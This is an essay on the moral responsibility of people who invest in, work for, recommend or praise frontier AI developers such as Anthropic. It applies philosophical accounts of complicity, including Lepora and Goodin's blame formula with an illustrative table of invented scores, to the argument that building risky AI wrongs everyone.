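# Complicity and moral responsibility in supporting a risky frontier AI developer

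## Who supports frontier AI developers, and what they are accused of

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the people who fund these companies, work for them or praise them also believe that the technology could end in catastrophe, including the death of everyone. They usually back one company because they think it is more careful than its rivals. Whether they share responsibility for the harm it may do is a moral question, and moral philosophers have long studied similar cases, in which people help a dangerous enterprise in the hope of making it less bad.

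The AI case is unusual in how plainly some supporters state the danger themselves. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly working on the risks of advanced AI, and moved to Anthropic late in 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he put the chance that this technology destroys the entire human future at ten per cent or more. He thought there was "a serious chance" that Anthropic itself would cause, or play an important part in, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. He added that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that no developer had an adequate plan for avoiding it. One reader commented that the essay read like a complete case for staying away. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections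 differently.

### The feared catastrophe, and the case for a least bad company

"Doom" is the usual shorthand for several different paths to disaster. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), they range from bad actors who weaponize AI to advanced systems that escape human control. Carlsmith worries most about loss of control. The leading developers are trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. If such a system pursued aims its makers never intended, a problem called misalignment, people might be unable to stop it.

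Estimates of the risk vary, and all are considered guesses that nobody can check against a track record. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for early work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. The worry is also common outside the companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A supporter's own estimate still matters a good deal when judging their conduct, because someone who believes the figure is 10 per cent cannot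 treat the work as an ordinary job.

Carlsmith defends helping Anthropic, though he concedes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it. In his view, the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway. If so, it could matter which company leads. A leading company can do safety research on the most powerful models, set an example that others may follow, and bring lawmakers evidence of danger that they will find credible. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

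He acknowledges that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that some of them might do more good elsewhere. He also distrusts any story in which the company does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. The argument has a further gap. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment", so being the least bad does not by itself make a company good enough to help.

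### Kinds of supporter

A supporter, in what follows, is anyone who knowingly helps a developer with money, work, recommendation or praise. Six kinds come up again and again:

- A donor gives a developer money and expects no financial return, as OpenAI's first backers did when it was purely a charity.
- An investor buys a share of the company and profits if it grows.
- An employee contributes labour, whether on safety, on making models more capable or on running the business, and often receives shares as part of the pay.
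- A recommender advises other people to work for the company, invest in it or buy from it.
- A public admirer praises the company, and so adds to its reputation for being careful.
- A recipient accepts money from the company or its staff, and may lend it respectability or go quiet about its faults.

Recipients fit the definition least well, since they receive money from the developer's side. They belong on the list because a safety charity can help a donor by accepting a gift, and because the sums are becoming very large. In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee said that the company matches donations of staff shares three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter.

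Some people also hold more than one of these roles. Carlsmith was about to become an employee and, in time, a shareholder, and he already owned stock in other companies exposed to AI. One early investor, quoted in *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, described a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The investor doubted that refusing to invest would have slowed anything much, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money.

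### Anthropic and the safety movement in November 2026

Anthropic is the hard case because the people who fear AI most did much to build the company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Several former employees told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that the founders did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good.

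Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of the offering at about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company and the rest for existing shareholders who sold. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) gives a lower figure of $81.3 billion, which leaves out the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, Nolan reports, and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

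A company that can raise such sums has little need for a worried donor's money, so withholding it is less likely to slow the company down, and giving it is less likely to gain the donor any influence.

The same day, more than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and police arrested around four, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Many were demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was among them. Anthropic had already faced other complaints. Earlier in the year, it had dropped what the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called a core safety commitment, and more than 1,000 people have signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which criticizes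 the company, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

Nolan describes prominent figures in the safety field who now see Anthropic as a threat. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". It is hard to tell how widely the field shares this view, because Adler was reporting the opinions of people he knew and Nolan writes only of "some" prominent figures.

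In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety," in which it would push rivals to compete on safety by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. The spokesperson said the company remained true to that vision. Amodei went further at the Nasdaq ceremony, promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. In a September essay, he had called the company's course a "middle way" between building the technology recklessly fast and not building it, which would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states.

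Outsiders have reason to ask what would hold the company to the promise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders joins them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The employees' combined holdings are worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR.

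Much of this criticism extends to the people who helped the company. The simplest charge is that they make a dangerous institution stronger. Carlsmith himself says that, as a first approximation, a new employee amplifies whatever the institution is already doing, so if the institution does net harm, the employee probably does too. He thinks particular kinds of work can be exceptions. Critics also say that supporters vouch for the company. When someone known for worrying about AI risk joins, outsiders may conclude that the company is safer than it is, and Carlsmith wrote partly to limit that effect.

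*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them. This charge is hard for insiders to settle. In reply to Carlsmith's essay, one Anthropic employee said they hardly ever thought about the value of their company shares when arguing for costly safety measures. Someone fairly responded that people do not notice everything that sways them. Carlsmith admitted that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept shares for the time being.

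Another complaint concerns what supporters fail to do. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you expect to do it more safely than the competition, but argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. The demand is aimed at the people running the companies, but it is easy to extend to supporters who rely on the same circumstances as a reason to help.

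### Wrong, blame and the two kinds of defence

These charges differ in kind, so an answer to one may not answer another. An act is wrong if the person ought not to have done it, and the person is blameworthy if we may fairly hold it against them. A man who hits a nurse while delirious with fever does something wrong but isn't blameworthy. Conversely, an engineer might deserve criticism for her reason for joining a developer, even if taking the job was permissible and her work made the models safer. She might have joined for what Carlsmith mentions as a bad reason for building superintelligence, that others will do it anyway and "I want to be part of the action".

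Two sorts of defence match the two sorts of charge. A justification is a reason that makes an act permissible, all things considered. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but removes or reduces the blame, as when a hiker takes a stranger's pack after mistaking it for their own. Everyday speech blurs the two. So8res uses the word "excuse" for the companies' claim that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. If that claim is true and weighty enough, it is a justification, because building the technology was then the right thing to do. An investor who says that a company deceived them about its plans is offering an excuse.

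Whether someone has a justification or an excuse also matters for those who help them. A justification generally covers people who help knowingly and for the same reason, so if the hiker may break the window, a friend may hand over the rock. An excuse covers only the person who has it, so the deceived investor's ignorance does not excuse a colleague who knew the truth, and it stops excusing the investor once the truth comes out. If building frontier AI is justified, then, its supporters may have done nothing wrong by helping, but if it is wrong and the builders merely have an excuse, each supporter needs their own defence.

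That presupposes a difference between doing a thing and contributing to it. Anthropic trains and releases Claude; a shareholder or an admirer does neither. Philosophers call the party that commits a wrong the principal, and use the word complicity for the responsibility of someone else who knowingly contributes to it. The company and the supporter therefore need to be judged separately, and either one can act wrongly when the other does not. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, but he denies that his decision depends on this, because he thinks a person can rightly do safety work inside an institution that does net harm. Conversely, a supporter could act badly in supporting a company that had done nothing wrong, for example by recommending it to friends based on claims the supporter had never checked.

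The last distinction is between judging an act by what was foreseeable when the person acted and judging it by what actually happened. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent without the careful company and 12 per cent with it. Backing the company is then a good bet, at least on this measure, since it removes a fifth of the danger. Yet the catastrophe still happens in 12 of every 100 such worlds, and in some of those the company that people backed causes it. If we judged by results, we would condemn the supporters in those 12 worlds and acquit them in the other 88, although they did the same thing on the same evidence in all of them. If the company instead raised the risk from 12 to 15 per cent, supporting it would be a bad bet, but judging by results, we would still acquit its supporters in 85 worlds out of 100.

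Although this looks like a decisive reason to judge by foresight, people also judge by results. If two drivers are equally drunk and one gets home while the other kills a child, most people blame the second more. Philosophers call this moral luck. One common response is to base blame on what was foreseeable, but to accept that whoever causes a death owes an explanation, an apology and some attempt at repair, which the lucky driver does not. That division may work well enough for lesser AI disasters. After extinction, nobody would be left to receive an apology or pass judgement, so any useful verdict on that risk has to be reached beforehand.

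A harm is foreseeable if a careful person in the supporter's position could have learned of it by making reasonable enquiries, even if the supporter avoided looking. Supporters such as Carlsmith are unusual in having published their estimates of the risk, so they could hardly claim later that nobody knew the technology was dangerous. They could still be honestly mistaken about whether the company they help makes catastrophe more or less likely. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but writes that he is "less sure than I'd like to be" about it.

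## What complicity is

Someone who lends a gang a car for a robbery has a part in it. Nearly everyone would accept this, but they might disagree about why. One explanation is that the car helped the robbery to happen. Another is that the lender meant to contribute to the robbery, whether or not the gang turned out to need the car. Some people would also blame a friend who gave no help but openly sided with the robbers.

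It matters which explanation is right because some supporters of a frontier AI developer help it a great deal without feeling part of it, and others feel part of it but hardly help. Under every explanation, a supporter is complicit only if the principal has done something wrong.

### Helping to cause a wrong

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that nobody can be an accomplice without making a causal contribution. In his view, principals and accomplices both change the world, but accomplices do so through a principal's actions. If a woman pays a hitman to shoot her rival dead and he does, she causes the death, since he would not have fired without the money. But she is not the killer, and she has to answer for contributing to the killing he commits.

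Gardner pointed out that many serious wrongs, such as killing and torture, are acts a person cannot commit by getting somebody else to do them. We are directly responsible for what we do, and responsible for what others do only to the extent that our own acts contribute to it.

Requiring a link between the accused and the wrong fits the way people usually argue about blame. Someone accused of complicity tends to reply that they had nothing to do with the wrong, and the accuser then has to find a link. The requirement also separates helping from trying to help. Gardner agreed with English law that assistance that has no effect on the wrongdoer is only a failed attempt. The attempt may be wrong in itself, but it isn't complicity.

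Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a potential contribution is enough for complicity. They reason that morality is supposed to guide people before they act, when nobody yet knows what the act will lead to. A back-up assassin has made a potentially essential contribution even if the first assassin's shot kills the target. Their approach suits AI risk better than Gardner's, because people have to judge contributions to extinction before it happens.

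Lepora and Goodin set a minimum standard with three parts. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. The person must know, or be to blame for not knowing, that they are contributing. They must also know, or be to blame for not knowing, that what they are contributing to is wrong. Anyone who meets this standard has "a case to answer", though they may have a good answer to it.

A helper can be complicit without wanting the wrong to succeed. Lepora and Goodin imagine a wife who secretly drugs her husband so that she can see her lover, and a doctor who knows this and prescribes the drugs for a huge fee. The doctor doesn't care about the affair, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to buy another, but he is still complicit. By the same reasoning, a supporter who hopes nobody ever builds superintelligence can be complicit in a company's attempt to build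 it. Catholic moral theology, for one, however, gives the helper's intention much more weight.

Causal accounts have trouble with cases in which a wrongdoer gets more help than he needs. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward 2017) describes a villain who openly collects money to hire a hitman. Hundreds of criminals send small sums, which add up to far more than the hitman's fee. Every donor seems to share the blame for the murder. But no single gift was needed for the murder to happen, and any given donor's money might never have been spent.

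Gardner discusses a similar case in which someone lends a burglar tools that the burglar could have managed without. He argues that the lender has still added a burglary to the wrongs they helped with. The fact that the burglary would have happened anyway is a defence only if the lender had this in mind and acted to avoid something worse. Lepora and Goodin's test also counts against this defence, because each gift might have been essential if enough of the other donors might have dropped out. Bazargan-Forward doubts that slightly raising the chance of a murder can make a donor liable for the murder itself, once it is clear that the gift changed nothing. This doubt has force when we assign blame afterwards, but much less when a donor is deciding whether to give, because nobody yet knows which gifts will matter. Supporters of an AI company often defend themselves in a similar way, by saying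 that the company would do just as well without them.

### Doing one's part in what a group does

In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of the book *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) observes that groups and institutions produce the most important harms of modern life, and that single members rarely make a difference to them. If people were responsible only for their own effects, nobody would be responsible for what they do together, so Kutz thought that cases of this kind needed a different starting point.

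Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part in the raids, which Kutz considers inhumane and of no strategic value. Philosophers usually say that the resulting firestorm killed 35,000 people, but a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that the number was at most 25,000. There were so many aircraft that the fire would have been much the same if any one crew had stayed at home. Each airman could therefore tell the survivors, with some truth, that he had not caused their suffering, and if he is responsible only for his own effect, he owes them no further answer.

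In Kutz's view, an airman is connected to the firestorm by his participatory intention, the intention to do his part in something a group does together. Every crew member had this intention, so each carried out the bombing as a member of the group and is accountable for it, whatever difference his own bombs made.

This does not make each airman guilty of tens of thousands of killings. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, treats participatory intention as a threshold above which a person is accountable in some form, but what they owe depends on their position and on who is asking. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an essay on the book, describes what that could mean for the airmen. Nobody should accuse them of homicide, but they have a permanent moral connection to the fire that someone at home in Iowa lacks. They owe regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for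 peace with Germany after the war. An airman who said he didn't care what happened because he had no effect on the number of deaths would have something wrong with him. Most readers will probably agree, and their agreement is the best evidence for Kutz's account.

The account is less useful for understanding people who help from outside. Bazargan-Forward imagines a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees robbers inside it and a police car approaching. She pretends to need help, the police stop for her, and the robbers get away. The law can treat her as an accessory, but she and the robbers did not act together in any ordinary sense, because they never knew she existed.

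Lepora and Goodin raise a related objection, that Kutz conflates participating in a project, which people do from the inside, with contributing to it, which they can do from the outside. If you give money to a Boy Scout at the door, you contribute to the troop's project without joining the troop. Kutz does not excuse outsiders, but treats their contributions separately as "facilitation", where one person aids another's wrong without intentionally promoting it. So intending to do one's part may be enough for complicity, but it can hardly be necessary.

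One can also accept Kutz's verdict on Dresden and keep a causal account. Lepora and Goodin say that each pilot's act was potentially essential, and that the pilots' acts together made up the firebombing. Even if the city would have burned anyway, each crew also affected exactly how and when it burned. This is a fair reply on the narrow question of whether the airmen were causally involved. But Kutz has the stronger argument overall on how an airman should feel, because the causal reply does not explain why he should feel much worse about the raid than his own tiny effect would warrant.

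Other philosophers have altered the account to cover more people. Lawson (2013) would blame anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, even if they fail to contribute to it. That would cover an employee who says they are only there for the salary. Bazargan-Forward looks instead at who acts on whose behalf. If someone agrees to pursue a goal you set, you can be liable for what they foreseeably do in pursuit of it, even if you did not cause them to do it. This would explain the guilt of the surplus donors, who paid for a murder to be committed on their behalf. It might also cover investors, if the company can be seen as acting for them.

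Neither version helps much with harms that nobody organizes, as when hundreds of trawler captains empty a fishery while each works independently. In *Being implicated*, Björnsson (2021) proposes that guilt over an outcome is fitting when the person's failure to care enough is part of the normal explanation for it. On that view, guilt can be fitting for the captains even if they had no joint plan and no single catch made the difference. A race between AI developers might be similar, since the rivals share no project and each can say that the others would have carried on without it.

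### Standing with a wrongdoer

People also use the word for those who side with a wrongdoer without helping. Reynolds suggests in *Complicity as Political Rhetoric* that someone who shows approval of workplace bullying may be complicit in it, even if they never communicate with the people who lead it. Reynolds thinks the same may perhaps be true of someone who merely stands aside. Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* allows that some accomplices are not responsible for the principal's wrong but only "tainted" by it.

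Associating with wrongdoers may be blameworthy even when it doesn't contribute to the wrong. If a man publicly applauds a massacre in a distant country, the victims' families could reasonably resent him more than someone who said nothing, even though the soldiers who carried it out will never hear of him. But association can also be innocent. A mother who visits her son in prison every week is standing by a criminal, and we would think less of her if she stopped.

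The difference between the two is approval. But if approval is what makes the man's conduct bad, it is hard to see why we should also give him a share in the killings. Gardner allows that associating with wrongdoers can itself be a wrong, one the associate commits as a principal and not as an accomplice. This seems the better description, because we can blame the man for his callousness without claiming that he contributed to the deaths.

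Reynolds would distrust any such attempt to make the word precise. He holds that complicity is too slippery to define exactly, and that its value is rhetorical because it draws attention to how people are involved in a wrong. People do often use the word loosely in politics, and probably in arguments about AI companies too. But knowing that an accusation is persuasive does little to help a supporter decide whether to resign.

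Expressive support for a developer usually has effects, because praise reaches customers, lawmakers and people considering a job there. If the praise influences them, it falls under the causal account. That leaves only private admiration for a purely expressive account to cover.

### Joint wrongdoing, condoning, standing by and profiting

Joint wrongdoing is more than complicity. Lepora and Goodin write in *On complicity and compromise*, their summary of the book for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, that people who cooperate in a wrong are all principals, each fully responsible for the outcome. In an armed robbery, the lookout and the getaway driver are robbers, as are the people holding the guns. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an outline of their scheme, has an example closer to AI. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to whatever harm others later do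 with it, but consultants who install a system for an oppressive regime and tailor it to track innocent people are doing the wrong themselves.

If training a dangerous model is the wrong, the developer's engineers who train it are probably co-principals along with the executives who order it, and "complicity" is too weak a word for their role. The word applies more naturally to a recruiter or an accountant. A safety researcher could be a co-principal or an accomplice, depending on whether their work goes into building the model or only into testing it.

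Condoning a wrong means forgiving or overlooking it. Condoning cannot contribute to a wrong that is wholly in the past, but Lepora and Goodin add that it can help keep a practice going and so contribute to the next wrong. Gardner makes much the same point in his review of Mellema's book, where he dismisses complicity "after the fact" as a lawyer's confusion. Someone who covers up a crime contributes to a new wrong, that of escaping justice, rather than to the original crime. Frontier AI development is a continuing activity, so a supporter who condones a broken safety promise this year may make the next one easier to break.

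Philosophers disagree more about whether failing to prevent a wrong is complicity. Gardner thought that merely failing to act could sometimes make someone an accomplice. A father who goes away for a month and leaves his toddler locked in the house without food kills the child. If he fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the child, he may be complicit in a killing. But stopping other people's wrongs is usually more burdensome and less effective than refusing to help with them, so Gardner expected most such failures to fall short of complicity.

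Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, use the term "acquiescence" for knowingly allowing a problem without contributing to it. Their example is a doctor at a fertility clinic that sells patients unproven extras. The doctor does not use the extras but says nothing when colleagues do. Stanbury and colleagues think the doctor still has some responsibility to act. It seems right to distinguish acquiescence from complicity, because almost everyone is failing to prevent the building of superintelligence, and if that were enough for complicity, a company's supporters would be no more complicit than its critics.

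Benefiting from a wrong is different from contributing to it. Gardner considers multinational companies that profit from cheap roads and railways built by slave labour. They may be compounding the wrong, but they did not bring it about. Likewise, someone whose life is saved by a drug that a developer's model helped to design has benefited from the company's work without contributing to it, whereas a paying customer has done both.

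### How Lepora and Goodin grade complicity

A person can be more or less complicit, and most of the interesting disputes about AI supporters are over how much. Lepora and Goodin, who had cases such as aid workers in refugee camps in mind, offer a formula for how blameworthy an act of complicity is. In words, it reads:

Blame for complicity = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

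Responsibility has three components: how voluntary the act was, whether the person knew that they were contributing, and whether they knew that the principal was doing wrong. Lepora and Goodin count both what a person knew and what they could and should have known. If any component is zero, responsibility is zero, and the total is also zero because responsibility multiplies both halves of the formula. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint therefore contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it.

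Badness here means how bad the principal's wrong is, regardless of who is to blame for it. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does so. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. An accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, not how guilty the principal is, so a developer's excuse does not excuse its supporters.

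Contribution has the most components, and centrality is the most important of them. An act's centrality is the share of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, in which the act would be essential. If a gang has a 70 per cent chance of entering a bank by the door and a 30 per cent chance of entering through the roof, and needs a ladder only for the roof, lending the ladder has a centrality of 0.3. Someone who funded a developer when it had few backers would have a far higher centrality than someone who bought a few shares in a $119.5 billion sale.

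The other components mostly concern how the act leads to the wrong:

- **Proximity** is closeness in the chain of causes. An act counts for less if many chances and choices still lie between it and the wrong.
- **Reversibility** matters because an act that nobody can undo may lock in what follows.
- **Frequency** appears in the authors' summary of the book: repeated help counts for more.
- **Timing** allows for help that comes after one wrong and sustains the next.
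- **Planning role** separates people who help to make the plan from people who follow it. A scientist who does a technical job on a nuclear bomb purely for pay is complicit, but contributes less in this respect than one who helped to plan it.
- **Responsiveness** is how far the helper adapts to make the plan succeed, as opposed to doing exactly what they were told and no more.

Shared purpose depends on how far the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly the helper holds them, and whether they guide what the helper does. Because shared purpose is added to the other half of the formula, a helper who shares none of the wrongdoer's purposes can still be to blame, and sharing them adds to the blame.

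The formula has some odd results. Its second half leaves out badness, so an eager helper in a shoplifting gets the same addition for eagerness as one in a massacre. A person who shares the purpose but contributes nothing would also get a positive score, although Lepora and Goodin say that such a person is not complicit. The formula therefore makes sense only for people who meet the minimum standard for complicity.

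The result is also *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame as far as this one consideration goes. Lepora and Goodin stress that complicity can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Stanbury and colleagues, who apply the grading to fertility doctors, say that the final verdict depends on how the doctor responds. The doctor might challenge the clinic, reduce their own part in the problem, or at least declare it and explain themselves.

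The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a symposium on the book in 2017. In *Complicity and torture* (2017), Henry Shue was persuaded that contributing to a wrong without sharing its purpose is sometimes right, but he objected to Lepora and Goodin's advice that doctors should treat torture victims who ask for treatment, even if this helps the torturers. He argued that torture regimes would not let a victim build a stable relationship with any one doctor, and that they control the situation too completely for a doctor to act independently. He also noted that torture can destroy a victim's capacity to decide. In their answer, *On complicity and compromise* (2016), Lepora and Goodin said that turning the victim away on that ground would leave him with no support, and might reinforce the torturers' message that he is as helpless as a child.

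Shue's point about control applies beyond prisons. If a safety researcher justifies working at a developer by the good they can do there, they need enough freedom inside the company to do it.

Philippe Calain's *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* called the book "utterly precise", but said that newcomers to humanitarian ethics might at first be disconcerted to see aid work used to illustrate complicity. Outside the symposium, Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, described the framework as "a bit clunky" but of real help to people thinking through a predicament. Slim expected some readers to find it too focused on consequences and to want flat refusals to deal with certain regimes or industries. Many opponents of frontier AI would share these objections.

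### Four supporters of one developer

Suppose a developer wrongly puts everyone at serious risk by training increasingly powerful models, and four people help it. An investor funded it soon after it was founded. A safety researcher on its staff tests models before release. A careers adviser recommends the company to dozens of people a year, and a blogger praises its caution to a few thousand readers.

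The scores below are invented. Responsibility is the product of its three components. Contribution is the average of the four components listed here, which leave out timing, planning role and responsiveness to keep the arithmetic short. Badness is 10 for everyone because the wrong is the same. Shared purpose runs from 0 to 5, and the purpose is to keep building at the frontier despite the danger.

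| | Investor | Safety researcher | Careers adviser | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge of contributing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge of wrongness | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Responsibility** | **0.8** | **1.0** | **0.9** | **0.4** |
| Centrality | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Proximity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Irreversibility | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
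| Frequency | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Contribution** | **0.45** | **0.5** | **0.4** | **0.2** |
| **Shared purpose** | **4** | **1** | **0** | **2** |
| **Blame** | **6.8** | **6.0** | **3.6** | **1.6** |

For the investor, the first half of the formula gives 0.8 × 10 × 0.45, or 3.6, and the second gives 0.8 × 4, or 3.2. The money mattered, nobody can take it back, and the investor wants the company to win. The researcher scores nearly as high for different reasons. The company would train its models without the researcher, but the researcher works near the dangerous part every day and knows exactly what is going on. The adviser wants only to reduce the risk, so the adviser's whole score comes from the recruits. The blogger has never thought much about whether the posts have any effect.

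The ranking is sensitive to how the factors are weighted. If shared purpose counts for half as much, the researcher overtakes the investor, by 5.5 to 5.2. If centrality is the only part of contribution that counts, the researcher drops from 6.0 to 2.0, below the adviser at 2.7. Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as an aid to making decisions, and do not claim that it can settle choices like these about what to count. It is useful for finding out what two people disagree about. Someone who thinks the researcher is hardly complicit, for instance, may believe that being replaceable matters more than being close to the work.

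The formula measures only what a person contributes to the wrong, so the researcher's score may also seem unfair because it leaves out any disaster that safety testing could prevent. That benefit should be weighed separately, and might outweigh the contribution.

Kutz's account would probably rank the researcher as the most complicit. Employees do their part in the company's joint work, and they would be accountable for it even if their own contribution changed nothing. An early investor who meant to help launch the venture would also count as a participant, though a more distant one. The adviser is harder to place, but one who works from outside and has no wish to advance the company's project looks like one of Kutz's facilitators, however many recruits they send. A devoted blogger might see each post as their part in the company's mission. Kutz could then count the blogger as a participant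 and the adviser as an outsider, even though the adviser helps the company far more.

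## Whether building frontier AI is a wrong one can be complicit in

Nobody can be complicit in a wrong that nobody commits. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so anyone who accuses a developer's supporters of complicity has to explain what the developer is already doing wrong. The usual answer is that it is gambling with other people's lives. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A frontier AI developer imposes a serious risk of death on everyone alive.
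2. Most of those people have not consented to the risk.
3. The benefits of the work do not justify it.
4. Anyone who imposes a serious risk of death on people, without their consent or a good enough reason, wrongs them even if no disaster follows.
5. So the developer is wronging everyone now.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares the developer to a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing you and the two relatives beside you. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty to hold back, because nobody knows the odds, billions of lives are at stake, and the company, unlike the driver, hasn't asked the people it puts at risk. But the comparison leaves out that AI's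 benefits might be far greater than five minutes saved, and that a company might be able to argue that the danger was already coming without it.

### How large the risk is, and whose it is

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts gave estimates, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. They named developers, along with governments and regulators, as most responsible for dealing with the risks. On average, they estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a single cyberattack that caused losses on that scale would count. For extinction, Saeri and colleagues cite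 a forecasting tournament that produced an estimate of about 3 per cent this century, but it took place in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits.

Some critics of the industry think such figures are worthless. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who fought regulation by sowing doubt about the science. It argues that AI companies protect themselves from regulation by flooding the debate with potential future dangers. If the risk of extinction is negligible, developers are not guilty of imposing it, though they may be guilty of other things. However, a company can have selfish reasons for talking about a real danger, so we can infer little from its motives about how big the danger is.

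All these estimates are for AI as a whole, but the argument is about one developer, which is responsible only for what it adds. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how disinformation, cyberattacks, lost wages and concentrated power could worsen one another until they added up to a catastrophe, with many companies and governments each contributing a little.

However, looking at each addition separately can hide the total. Häggström borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson's own figure was 2 per cent. If every company accepted that risk for each new model, and the risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to decide what risk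 is acceptable and how to track risks that build up across the industry.

### Eight million expected deaths

Suppose that one developer raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 10.1. There are about 8 billion people, so the expected number of extra deaths is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000

"Expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the developer's contribution kills nobody, and in the remaining case it kills everyone.

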